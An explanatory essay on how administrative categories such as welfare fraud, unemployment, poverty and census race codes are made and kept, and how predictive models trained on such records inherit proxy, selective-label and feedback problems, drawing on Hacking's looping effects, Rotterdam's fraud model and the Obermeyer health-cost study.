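# Administrative categories in machine learning, and how classified people change in response

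## Records, categories and looping effects

Governments, hospitals, schools and welfare offices sort people into categories to run their services. Many organisations now use the resulting records to build models that predict, for example, whether someone will fall ill, drop out of school or commit benefit fraud. Computer scientists study what happens to such a model when its use changes the data. Philosophers and historians have studied the older problem that people may change once others classify them, so that the classification no longer fits.

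### A claimant becomes a row

Imane is a pseudonym for a woman on municipal welfare in Rotterdam who feared repercussions from city officials if reporters used her real name. According to a 2023 story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund, officials told her at a meeting that she had brought the wrong bank statements and pressed her to log in to her account in front of them. She refused, and they suspended her benefits until she sent the right statements two days later.

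Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to select welfare claimants for fraud investigation. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues analysed the model for the newsroom Lighthouse Reports in *Suspicion Machines Methodology*. The city's data had a row for each claimant, with 315 variables. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, list fourteen of them with their coding. Sex is coded as 1 for women and 0 for men. Illness is recorded as the number of days the office excused someone from applying for jobs. Other columns hold caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a claimant's appearance. The column for spoken language has numerical codes for 265 languages, but many rows contain a 0, and the city admitted it did not understand what that meant.

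An *administrative record* is the data that an organisation creates about a person while running a service. Much of it consists of *administrative categories*, classes that an organisation's rules define for its own purposes. The American food-aid programme SNAP, for example, has a category called the "able-bodied adult without dependents". People in this category who do not meet a work requirement can, with some exceptions, receive aid for only three months in any 36. Reviewers who check individual cases record a person's status as a single digit on the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Quality Control Review Schedule*, which gives the category's upper age limit as 50 for the fiscal year 2023, 52 for 2024 and 54 from 2025. Healthy 53-year-olds with no dependants were therefore outside the category in 2024 and inside it in 2025.

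A 2025 law has since changed the work rules again. The Hamilton Project (2026), an American economic policy group, finds that practice differs from the written rules, and differs more under the new law. A code in a file is therefore evidence of how an office applied a rule, which may differ from what the rule requires.

Rotterdam used machine learning to turn its records into predictions. *Loops, ladders and links* (Fourcade and Johns, 2020) describes machine learning as automating the discovery of patterns in data without explicit programming. The columns a model takes as input are its *features*. One other column holds the *label*, or target variable, the recorded outcome the model has to predict. In Rotterdam the label was "yes fraud" or "no fraud", and it came from 12,707 past investigations.

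*Training* is the search for a rule that predicts the label from the features with few errors. Rotterdam's rule was a stack of 500 decision trees. Each tree puts a row through up to nine questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and produces a number. The software fits each new tree to the errors remaining from the earlier ones, then adds up the trees' numbers and rescales the total to a score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 claimants by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of those with the highest scores. Nobody gave the software a definition of fraud, so it relied only on the labels that earlier investigators had recorded.

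A *construct* is the thing one wants to know about. Here it was fraud, which in ordinary speech means deceiving the office for money. The city told Braun and colleagues that the law obliges claimants to tell the office when their finances or home life change, and that it wanted to find such changes quickly and point out these "illegalities". So a claimant who forgot to mention a new flatmate could end up with the same mark as one who hid a salary. A recorded quantity that stands in for an unrecorded construct, as these marks did for fraud, is called a *proxy*.

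Rotterdam suspended its model in 2021, but other welfare offices are adopting similar tools. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, for staff review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026) reports that a Michigan system combining AI with fixed rules checked 17,500 SNAP cases in three months before caseworkers approved them. State officials have not disclosed how often the system flags a correct case.

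### Hacking's moving targets

The story so far would be the same if the claimant neither knew nor cared how the office classified her. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking looked back on more than twenty years of work on cases where people do know and care in *Kinds of People* (2006), a British Academy lecture. He says we think of the poor, the obese or potential suicides as definite classes, and expect research to uncover their definite properties. But he argues that the research interacts with these people and changes them, so they are "moving targets". He calls this the *looping effect*. He uses "making up people" for the stronger case, in which a classification helps to bring a new kind of person into being. A shorter version of the lecture appeared the same year in the London Review of Books.

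Ian Hacking's standard example of a looping effect is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it in patients who seemed to have several distinct selves. At first a patient had two or three. Within a decade the average was 17, and the larger number had become part of the standard set of symptoms. Therapists had also begun trying to draw out more selves as part of the treatment. Psychiatrists attributed the condition to early sexual abuse that the patient had repressed, and patients who knew of this explanation then reported recovering memories of abuse.

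Hacking sorts the story into five elements:

- the classification, multiple personality, which at the time counted as a disorder;
- the people, whom he describes neutrally as "unhappy" or "unable to cope";
- the institutions, from clinics and a learned society to weekend courses for therapists and Oprah Winfrey's talk show;
- the knowledge, meaning whatever those institutions taught as basic fact, for instance that 5 per cent of the population had the condition;
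- the experts, who produce the knowledge, judge it and use it on patients.

He calls this framework banal. It is meant to block the idea that a name alone changes people. One doctor in Ontario, who thought the diagnosis worthless, asked a patient for her health insurance card and told her that the person on the card was the one he was treating. Hacking thinks that if the doctor convinced her, she probably became a very different person from the one a believer in the diagnosis would have helped her become. Because the same classification was available to either doctor, the expert would account for the difference.

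Rotterdam's welfare office fits the same five headings, but few of the claimants under investigation realised that the city was scoring them. Multiple personality, by contrast, was common knowledge, and patients learned from television what was supposed to be wrong with them.

### Engines that count, set norms and administer

The *London Review of Books* essay lists ten "engines" that drive the process, phrased as commands: count, quantify, create norms, correlate, medicalise, biologise, geneticise, normalise, bureaucratise, reclaim our identity. The first seven are ways of finding things out. Normalising means treating people to bring them closer to a norm. Bureaucratising is administrative, and the tenth engine is resistance, as when gay people took back control of a classification from the doctors and courts that had held it since the late nineteenth century.

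Rulers have counted people for tax and recruitment since biblical times, but counting *kinds* of people for other reasons mostly began after Napoleon. The new nation states collected figures on births, deaths, sickness, deviance and suicide. Reijula (2021), in *Hacking, Ian (1936-)*, explains that this "avalanche of numbers" let statisticians detect regularities across whole populations. Hacking adds in a note that when a census begins to count a new kind of people, those people may start to see themselves as a kind for the first time. Rising counts can also be hard to interpret. Obesity figures rose because more people became obese, but it is disputed whether autism has become more common or doctors have widened the definition and grown more alert to it.

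A norm turns such figures into a standard. In 1903 two American bodies, one of actuaries and one of insurance doctors, defined "overweight" as weighing more than the average for insured people of the same age, height and sex, which made the insurers' customers the standard for everyone else. In 1998 the World Health Organisation and various national bodies defined overweight as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) above 25, and obesity as one above 30. By Hacking's account, women at first averaged about 105 on intelligence tests, so the designers, who wanted a mean of 100, adjusted the questions until women averaged 100 as well.

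Of the engines Hacking describes, bureaucracy is the closest to administrative data, and he makes a point of speaking in its favor. Most prosperous countries have systems that identify children with developmental problems early in their schooling and assign them to special services. The people who run these systems regard them as an objective way of finding out who needs help. But the criteria they apply also come to define what counts as having the problem, which Hacking calls "an ongoing feedback effect". A smaller example comes from France, where the guaranteed minimum income was known as the RMI. The media began to call someone who lived on it an *RMIste*, and so did people in ordinary conversation.

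These are illustrations, which Hacking calls reminders. He leaves the question of how each engine changes people to psychology and sociology, and he does not measure how large the changes are.

### Whether a kind existed, and whether anyone could live as one

The essay separates two claims about whether multiple personality existed before psychiatrists went looking for it. Sentence A states that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Sentence B states that multiple personality "was not a way to be a person" in 1955, meaning that nobody then understood themselves as a multiple, or dealt with family, employers and counsellors as one, while by 1985 some people did.

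Hacking believes both sentences, but other people reject A. Enthusiasts for the diagnosis say that plenty of people had multiple personalities in 1955 and no doctor had noticed, while sceptics say that there were no real cases in 1985 either. Hacking thinks this heated quarrel is pointless. Both sides can accept B without changing their positions, which is one reason he bases his account of the looping effect on B.

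The other reason is the looping mechanism itself. A condition could be present in a population for centuries without affecting how anyone sees themselves. Once it becomes a way to live, people can adopt it, exaggerate it or reject it, which gives experts something new to describe.

For administrative categories, A is often trivial, since nobody received the RMI before it existed. B remains a real question, because a person can receive a benefit for years without ever thinking of herself as a kind of person. A benefit file contains the date on which someone acquired a code, but almost nothing about whether she came to think of herself in terms of it.

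Reijula explains the terms used for these ideas. An *interactive kind* is a class whose members can change because someone classifies them. Quarks form an *indifferent kind*, because how physicists describe them doesn't affect how they behave. By 2006 Hacking himself had dropped the idea that interactive kinds form a distinct class, though he kept the concept of the looping effect. Other writers still use the term "interactive kind".

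### Feedback loops and looping effects

A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's use changes the data on which its owners later train or judge it. Rotterdam had one because the city retrained its model every year on data that included the results of all three of its methods for choosing whom to examine: a random sample, studies of particular themes or groups, and the model's own ranking. People whom the model ranked high one year were therefore more likely to appear in its training data in a later year. This can happen without any claimant or official being aware of it. How far it distorted Rotterdam's scores is unknown, because Braun and colleagues had no access to the labels and could not tell which rows came from the random sample.

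Computer scientists know such loops well enough to have classified them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) represents the entire process of making decisions with a model as a closed circuit. Based on a review of 27 papers, it distinguishes five types of loop in that circuit, one of which runs through the features.

A looping effect requires that someone change because of a classification and that this change then affect the category. Altered data alone are not enough. People usually change because they are aware of the classification. As Reijula points out, classifications of people tend to carry a moral charge, so people want to belong to them or get out, and they behave accordingly. Treatment can also change people without their awareness, as when a therapy alters a small child who has never heard the name of her diagnosis. The essay mentions a rival view on which treatments,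 whether drugs or behavioural therapies, change people and ideas do not.

By this test, multiple personality was a looping effect, because patients' behavior changed the list of symptoms that defined the disorder. Rotterdam's yearly retraining was only a feedback loop. It changed whose records the model learned from but not the legal duty to report changes, so the meaning of "illegality" stayed the same.

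Fourcade and Johns describe social media users who look at what the software has produced from their past behaviour and adjust what they do next, while the software trains on the results, including its own earlier output. These users can see some of the software's output, but a welfare claimant who does not know that a score exists can respond only to what officials do with it, such as summoning them to a meeting or suspending a payment.

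An organisation defines a category and its staff record people under it. A model learns to predict one of the recorded outcomes, and officials act on the predictions. Claimants and the staff who deal with them respond, and their behaviour goes into new records. Sometimes someone then revises the category. A feedback loop can run from new records back to the model without any such response, but a looping effect has to change the category. Rotterdam changed its selection of variables four times before it withdrew the system, and each change revised the model rather than the category.

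## How administrative categories are made and why they last

Rotterdam's model builders worked with columns that other people had defined years before. Such a column usually begins with a law or budget that treats groups of people differently. Officials then design a form, write coding rules that reduce the answers to a short list, and leave clerks to decide the cases that don't fit. Once officials have published totals for some years, they want new totals to be comparable with the old ones.

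### From a legal line to a published series

In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott asks how governments learned enough about their subjects to classify them. He describes villages where several households held rights over the same piece of land: one could plough it, while others could graze animals on the stubble or collect fallen wood. A distant tax office could not use such a complicated arrangement, so its surveyors made a cadastral map, a register that gave every plot one owner, who owed the tax. Scott argues that the map was useful because it left out most of what the villagers knew, and he calls the result *legibility*.

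Counting people requires a similar simplification. In *The Politics of Large Numbers* (1993), the French statistician and historian Alain Desrosières calls it a *convention of equivalence*, an agreement to treat people who differ in countless ways as the same for one purpose. A laid-off welder and a graduate who has never had a job count as "two unemployed" only once someone has agreed to ignore their differences. Desrosières did not think this made the figures fictions. Once offices pay benefits and governments set budgets by them, the convention is a fact that people have to deal with.

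Small details of a form change the data it collects. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House agency that sets American statistical standards, gives an example in *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024). Its advisers wanted people to feel free to choose several racial or ethnic groups, so they proposed adding the note "you may report more than one group" to the question. But in testing, the note considerably reduced the number of people who reported more than one group, and OMB dropped it. Countries also offer different answer options for the same question. Ciston (2025), in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, cites research on European records of migrants in which some countries divided education and marital status more finely than others.

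Respondents also write answers that are not on the printed list. The Census Bureau codes each response by giving it a number, and a code list determines which group that number belongs to, so someone has to decide every border case in advance. In a 2015 test, most people who identified as Armenian, Somali or Sudanese did not choose "Middle Eastern or North African" when the form offered it. OMB therefore left these groups out of the examples for its new category of that name and called for more research, although several members of the public had asked for them to be included.

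Rules don't cover every case, so whoever fills in the record has to decide some of them. American census-takers once judged by eye who was "mulatto", then the term for people of mixed Black and white ancestry. Martínez-Fernández (2021), in *The 2020 U.S. Census*, notes that Black and mulatto census-takers tended to use the term more often than white ones. Part of any difference between two districts in the number of people recorded as mulatto could therefore come from the race of the census-takers.

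Publishing official totals makes the categories behind them harder to change. Once readers can compare this year's figure with last year's, an official who changes a definition has to explain what happened to the trend. Governments had often treated such figures as state secrets, but in the nineteenth century they began to print them in bulk. They also collected far more of them, a growth Ian Hacking traces in *The Taming of Chance* (1990). The first American census, in 1790, asked each household four questions. The tenth, in 1880, had 13,010 questions, spread over separate schedules for people, farms, firms, hospitals and churches.

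### Unemployment

For most of the nineteenth century, English officials counted paupers, people who received relief under the Poor Law. The label carried a judgement, and a man without work was suspected of not wanting to work. Zajko (2023), in *Automated Government Benefits and Welfare Surveillance*, traces the division of the poor into "deserving" and "undeserving", and a worry about idleness that is thousands of years old.

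Early statisticians built models on these records. In 1899 George Udny Yule published one of the first multiple regressions on social data, a method that estimates how an outcome varies with several recorded quantities. He wanted to know whether "out-relief", help given to people at home instead of in a workhouse, increased pauperism. But he measured pauperism by the number of people on relief, so a district that turned applicants away lowered its measured pauperism whether or not anyone there became less poor. More than a century later, Rotterdam's fraud labels had the same weakness because they recorded what an office had done.

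Reformers separated unemployment from poverty by looking for its cause in the labour market instead of in the worker's character. William Beveridge, later the architect of Britain's welfare state, made this argument in his 1909 book, *Unemployment: A Problem of Industry*. The labour exchanges that Britain opened in 1910 gave officials a practical test, because a man who registered and found no vacancy had shown that he was willing to work. A 1911 act then insured workers in selected trades against losing their jobs. Desrosières points out that the category also presupposed regular wage work, since a peasant with little to do in January has no employer who has let him go.

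When the Massachusetts labour bureau counted the unemployed in 1878, its head, Carroll Wright, told local officials to include only grown men who really wanted a job, and arrived at about 22,000. In the 1930s, American statisticians still used willingness to work to decide who counted as unemployed, but they came to think it too subjective. Interviewers for the national survey that began in 1940 instead asked what a person had done during one particular week.

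Most countries now follow some version of a standard for measuring unemployment that the International Labour Organization adopted in 1982. To be unemployed, a person must have done no paid work in the survey week, be available to start, and have taken an active step to find a job recently, usually within four weeks. One hour of paid work is enough to make someone employed, so a waiter who wants full-time work but got a single shift counts as employed. The definition of unemployment leaves out a miner who stopped applying because the only mine closed, and a mother who wants a job but can't start until she finds childcare. The US survey does not cover prisoners. American officials publish broader measures that add some of these people, but the "unemployment rate" in headlines is the narrow one.

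A benefit office uses "unemployed" for another group, the people who have registered with it and satisfy its rules. Someone whose entitlement has run out can drop off the register and still count as unemployed in the survey, while a claimant who works a few hours can be on the register and count as employed in the survey. A model trained on benefit files to identify unemployed people therefore learns to identify people who are registered.

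### The American poverty line

Mollie Orshansky, an economist at the US Social Security Administration, wanted to compare the risk of poverty among different kinds of family. She published her full method in January 1965. Nobody had an accepted figure for what a family needed to spend on rent or clothes, but the Department of Agriculture had worked out what adequate diets cost. Orshansky took the cheapest, the "economy" plan, which the department intended for temporary or emergency use. A 1955 survey had found that families of three or more spent about a third of their after-tax income on food, so she multiplied the cost of the diet by three. For a non-farm family of four in 1963:

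- cost of the economy diet for a year: about $1,043, or 71 cents per person per day
- poverty threshold: 3 × $1,043, or about $3,128

Orshansky used a multiplier of 3.7 for couples, because small households spend a larger share of their income on fixed costs, and set the threshold for people living alone at about 80 per cent of a couple's. Further adjustments for children, age, farm residence and the sex of the head of the family brought the number of thresholds to 124.

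When President Johnson declared a "war on poverty" in 1964, his economists were using a flat poverty line of $3,000 for every family, which treated a retired couple like a couple with six children. The agency running the anti-poverty programme switched to Orshansky's thresholds in May 1965. In 1969 OMB's predecessor made them the official statistical measure and decided that the line would from then on rise only with consumer prices.

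That decision froze the multiplier. Prices rose a little more than tenfold between 1963 and 2024, which brought the line for a family of four to about $32,000. American households now spend about an eighth of their budgets on food, so redoing the calculation with that share would mean multiplying by eight, which gives a line of roughly $85,000. Few economists would defend that number, since the food share fell largely because households grew richer, but it shows how much the line depends on one ratio from 1955. The definition of income is just as old. Officials compare the threshold with a family's cash income before tax, which excludes food aid and tax credits, so doubling SNAP benefits would not lift any family over the official line.

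In 1995 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences recommended replacing the official US poverty measure. Since 2011 the Census Bureau has also published a supplemental measure that counts food aid and tax credits and adjusts for local housing costs, but the official measure remains in place.

Orshansky's thresholds have survived decades of criticism partly because money depends on them. The health department issues a simplified version every year, and other programmes set their income limits as multiples of it. SNAP's usual limit on gross income is 130 per cent of the line, and adults in states that expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, qualify up to 138 per cent. A new line would change who is eligible, and an adjustment for housing costs would favour some states over others. Another reason, according to the economist Rebecca Blank's *How to Improve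 Poverty Measurement in the United States* (2008), is that the White House controls the definition through OMB, and no president wants to announce a revision that raises the poverty rate.

### The American race question

The census has asked about race since 1790, but for changing reasons. Nobles (2000), in *History Counts*, describes how senators debating the 1850 form argued over whether to record each person's "degree of removal" from pure white and black races, then voted to add "mulatto". Census-takers wrote B for black or M for mulatto. Nobles argues that from then until 1930 the census deliberately served race science. USAFacts' *How the Census collected race and ethnicity data from 1790 to 2020* quotes the 1870 instructions, which told census-takers that "important scientific results" depended on classifying people correctly.

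US census officials dropped the category "mulatto" in 1900, brought it back for 1910 and 1920, and abolished it in 1930, when they told census-takers to record as "Negro" anyone of mixed white and Black ancestry, "no matter how small the percentage of Negro blood". Hochschild and Powell (2008), in *Racial Reorganization and the United States Census 1850–1930*, find the rest of the census's racial classification equally inconsistent. Officials divided Asians by nationality, placed Latin Americans variously as white, mulatto or a race of their own, and labeled South Asian immigrants of every faith "Hindoo". According to the Pew Research Center's *What Census Calls Us* (2020), census-takers commonly decided a person's race through 1950, and Americans could choose their own from 1960.

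Civil rights law gave the question a new purpose, which was to monitor discrimination in jobs, housing and schools. Agencies needed comparable figures to do this, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) gave them a common list of categories. It disclaimed any scientific basis for the categories and warned against using them to decide eligibility. Agencies could collect more detail if the extra groups could be combined into the basic ones. They had to report a person of mixed origins under the single category that best matched the person's "recognition in his community", meaning how others there saw them.

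| Standard | How the form asks | Minimum categories |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Separate questions preferred, one combined question allowed; one category per person | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White; Hispanic as an ethnicity |
| 1997 | Two questions when people answer for themselves; more than one race allowed | The 1977 races, but with Asian separate from Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander; Hispanic or Latino as an ethnicity |
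| 2024 | One question; any number of answers | The 1997 races, plus Middle Eastern or North African and Hispanic or Latino, all on the same footing |

The 1997 split of "Asian or Pacific Islander" resulted from a campaign by Native Hawaiians, who made up about 3 per cent of the combined group, so its averages gave almost no information about them. They asked to join the American Indian category, as fellow indigenous people. Tribal governments objected because they relied on that category's data to run programmes for American Indians. The interagency committee reviewing the standard recommended no change. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB)'s *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) records about 7,000 preprinted yellow postcards opposing that recommendation. OMB overruled the committee and created a separate category, in which Native Hawaiians would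 be about 60 per cent. Nobody had formally requested this, because the committee had ruled out additional categories and the campaigners had not thought it was an option.

Requests for an Arab or Middle Eastern category failed in the same review because the people making them did not agree on a definition. By 2024 OMB had enough research and public support to add one. It also combined the questions on race and Hispanic origin. In the 2020 census, 43.5 per cent of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million, had either given no race or been counted under "Some Other Race" alone. In a test covering 1.2 million homes, a combined question had greatly reduced the use of that category. Critics feared that Afro-Latinos would now tick only "Hispanic or Latino". The large test found no significant drop in their numbers, but in a set of interviews about half of the Afro-Latino participants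 ticked only that box.

Agencies originally had until March 2029 to comply with the new standard. The second Trump administration has slowed the change without repealing it. In September 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the standard was in effect but postponed its deadlines, the last by six months. That December an official said publicly for the first time that the government might not use the new categories, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported. The Office of Management and Budget (2026) then gave agencies until March 2027 just to submit their plans. In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to put the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, its largest sample survey, and went back to the 1997 standard, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026).

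In September the bureau went further and proposed dropping all questions about race from the ten-yearly census. The Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) argues that a count for dividing up seats in Congress should be "colorblind". Contreras (2026), in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*, reports more than 100,000 public comments. An outside analysis of some 52,000 of them found that 86 per cent opposed the overall proposal, though commenters are not a random sample of the public. Comments closed on 2 November. The administration must send Congress its list of question topics by 1 April 2027, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026), and Congress has the final say. The 2024 standard is currently in force, but the main survey still follows the 1997 standard. The next census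 may not follow either standard.

### What holds a category in place, and what breaks a series

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), treat classification as infrastructure, like pipes or railway gauges. People build on it and stop noticing it until it fails them. This dependence explains much of why categories are slow to change. The federal race categories appear on school registration forms, mortgage applications and death certificates, each processed by software that accepts only a fixed set of codes. OMB's advisers wanted agencies to adopt the 2024 standard within four years. Agencies asked for longer and got five, partly because some programmes depend on data from organisations outside the federal government.

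Laws and funding formulas also make categories harder to change, as with the poverty line, because a new definition takes money or legal standing from somebody. The 1977 rule that detailed categories must add up to the basic groups was a less visible obstacle. An agency could record Samoans separately, but had to be able to report them as "Asian or Pacific Islander", so every more detailed scheme kept the old groups.

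Old categories also last because people want to compare data over time. The committee behind the 1997 revision insisted on a "crosswalk", a method for translating between old and new categories, but it also promised agencies that they would not have to update historical records. With a crosswalk, an analyst can merge the two new groups to recreate the old "Asian or Pacific Islander" total, except for people who ticked several races, but cannot split a 1995 file into the new groups, because the old code did not record who was Hawaiian. A model trained on files from before and after the change therefore has two codes for the same kind of person, and may treat the difference as information about them.

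People who choose several races are harder to match to older data, because the old form would have made them pick one. Statisticians can use a method called bridging to estimate which one they would have picked. They can also count everyone who ticked a given race, alone or with others, which gives an upper limit for each group. Neither method recovers the answer a particular person would have given.

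When officials change a question while the population is also changing, the figures alone cannot separate the two effects. Contreras reports that the number of Americans recorded with two or more races rose from 9 million in 2010 to 33.8 million in 2020, or from 2.9 to 10.2 per cent of the population. The Census Bureau attributes a substantial share of this rise to better question design, coding and processing, and the rest to demographic change. A model trained on the raw figures would overstate the growth of the multiracial population, because part of the increase came from the bureau's changes in method.

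American labour statisticians took more care with a similar problem. Until 1993, their interviewers began by asking what a person had been doing for most of the past week, and often offered women "keeping house" as a possible answer. A woman who was also looking for a job could therefore be left out of the unemployment count. Before switching to a new questionnaire in 1994, officials tested it on a separate sample for eighteen months while the old survey continued. Their first comparison of the two surveys suggested that the new questions would raise the unemployment rate by half a percentage point, but later analysis of the overlap found a much smaller effect.

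### The case for counting

Despite the history of these categories, many of the people they describe have asked for more of them. Native Hawaiians, for example, wanted figures on their own housing, schooling and jobs, but could not get them because they were counted in a group in which 97 per cent of people were not Native Hawaiian.

Part of the reason is that analysts need the same categories in two counts. To find out whether a group gets less help than it is entitled to, they divide the number who receive help by the number who qualify. Meghan Maury-Fox, who served on the committee behind the 2024 standard, told Talking Points Memo that such comparisons had shown Black and Latino communities using SNAP less than their share of eligible people would predict. MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, says that it needs reliable census data to investigate voting-rights complaints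 and win cases. Unemployment figures similarly help people recognise a slump, which looked like a spread of idleness when the records showed only paupers.

Opponents reply that counting by race keeps race in use as a basis for policy. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the current head of OMB, calls the federal standard the foundation of "state-sanctioned racism". Some discrimination can be detected without official categories. Researchers send employers matched job applications under different names and compare the replies, even in France, where the state collects very little data on race. But these experiments measure how employers treat invented applicants, so they cannot provide a death rate or the number of eligible families who never applied for food aid.

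If the census dropped its race question, the Census Bureau would still ask about race in the American Community Survey. That survey relies on the full census as its benchmark, and it is not designed to count the population, as former congressional census aide Terri Ann Lowenthal told Axios (*Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, 2026). Official classification by race would also continue, because the bureau already combines government and other records to assign a race to people in administrative data. Its proposal leaves open whether these assignments would replace people's own answers in 2030.

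## What a model optimises when its label is an official decision

An analyst who builds a predictive model usually takes the categories in a file as they are and picks one column as the label. The software then works towards that column and nothing else. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give the standard formula for scoring a model f on n people. For person i, xᵢ stands for the features, yᵢ for the recorded label, and ℓ for a penalty that depends on how far the prediction is from the label:

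empirical error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Training searches for an f that makes this average small on one set of people, and testing recomputes the average on people outside that set. If the test group is a large random sample of some population, the result estimates the *expected error*, the average penalty across that population.

A common penalty is the squared difference between the recorded label Y and the prediction c. Among people with the same features X, the average penalty is lowest when c is the mean of their recorded labels, so the best possible model under this penalty predicts E[Y | X]. This mean depends only on the labels as recorded, not on what they were supposed to mean. If an office wrongly marks one in five honest claimants as fraudsters, a model that predicts the office's marks scores better than one that correctly predicts who committed fraud.

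When a model's label comes from an official rule, the model is optimised to predict the outcome as that rule defines it. Bach, Kern and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of modeling decisions in statistical profiling*, used German unemployment records to build models that predict which newly unemployed people will become long-term unemployed. They took their label from the German Social Code, which defines long-term unemployment as more than a year of continuous unemployment. Training courses for the unemployed and illnesses of up to six weeks do not interrupt the year. By this rule, 97,599 of the 643,690 unemployment spells in their data, or 15.2 per cent, were long-term.

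If parliament decided that a course does interrupt the year, a woman who took one in her tenth month would become a short-term case. A model trained on the new labels would predict lower risks for the kind of person the office sends on courses, although nobody's chance of finding a job had changed. Under the existing rule, a spell of unemployment also ends when someone stops dealing with the office, so a man who gives up after eleven months gets the same label as one who finds work.

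A label can differ from what the analyst wants to know for several reasons, and fixing one leaves the others in place:

- *Proxy gap.* The office recorded Y, but the analyst wants the construct Y∗. The model learns E[Y | X], which may differ from E[Y∗ | X].
- *Selective labels.* Officials found out the truth only about the people they examined. If S = 1 marks those people, the records can reveal E[Y∗ | X, S = 1], which may differ from E[Y∗ | X].
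- *Decision dependency.* An earlier decision changed the outcome itself. The model learns E[Y | X], the average outcome under past decisions, but the analyst wants E[Y(0) | X], where Y(0) is the outcome a person would have had without intervention.

### Health costs as a proxy for illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to rank patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and later outcomes of one widely used algorithm for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. Patients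 with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for enrolment, and the hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The program treated Black and white patients almost equally when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

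Both results can be true because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of it cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport and childcare, and to patients' relationships with doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care after researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. Their data do not show how much each cause contributed.

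To measure the effect on enrolment, they simulated a ranking with no health gap between Black and white patients. Wherever a white patient just above the cut-off had fewer chronic conditions than a Black patient just below it, they swapped the two. They repeated this until the Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of patients who qualified automatically rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

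They then trained three new models in the same way on different labels: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Among the 3 per cent of patients with the highest scores, 14.1 per cent were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7 per cent under the chronic-conditions model. The second figure is well below the simulation's 46.5 per cent, partly because the simulation swapped patients by their actual illnesses, which a real model has to predict. The cost model's highest-ranked patients accounted for 16.5 per cent of all costs, against 12.1 per cent for the conditions model's, so a hospital mainly interested in saving money would have some reason to keep the old label.

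Doctors made little difference to the proportion of enrolled patients who were Black. It was 19.2 per cent, and would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn patients at random from each score band. Choosing the patients in each band who were predicted to have the most health conditions would have raised it to 26.9 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and confirmed the finding. It worked with the researchers to test a label that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 per cent. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, telling the company to show that the tool did not discriminate or stop using it.

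Later work has used the case to study how proxies fail. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* shows that adding features to improve a model can backfire when the label is a proxy. An analyst should leave out a feature if, with the others held fixed, it moves the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions. Suppose people who live far from a clinic are slightly sicker but cost less because they rarely go. A model that includes distance would rank them lower, even though they need more help.

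*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a measure. That is true if the check compares scores with next year's bills. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem by comparing scores with diagnoses and blood tests, which is also a conventional check.

### Fraud where nobody looked

A welfare office has no fraud finding for a claimant it never investigated, whereas a hospital has a bill for every patient it treats. Suppose two groups of 1,000 claimants each have a true fraud rate of 10 per cent. The office randomly selects 40 per cent of group A and 10 per cent of group B to investigate, and every investigation reaches the correct finding.

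| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People committing fraud | 100 | 100 |
| People investigated | 400 | 100 |
| Cases in the records | 40 | 10 |
| Recorded cases as a share of all claimants | 4% | 1% |
| Recorded cases as a share of those investigated | 10% | 10% |

If the analyst treats everyone without a recorded case as honest, the model learns a fraud rate of 4 per cent for group A and 1 per cent for group B. It rates members of A as four times as risky, although the groups are identical. The recorded label here is Y = S × Y∗, which equals 1 only if a person committed fraud and someone investigated. Because the office chose at random within each group g:

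P(Y = 1 | g) = P(S = 1 | g) × P(Y∗ = 1 | g)

The model has learned the product of the fraud rate and the investigation rate, which for group A is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. More data would not help, since two groups of a million claimants would give the same 4 and 1 per cent. Retraining after officials act on the scores can make the difference between the groups larger.

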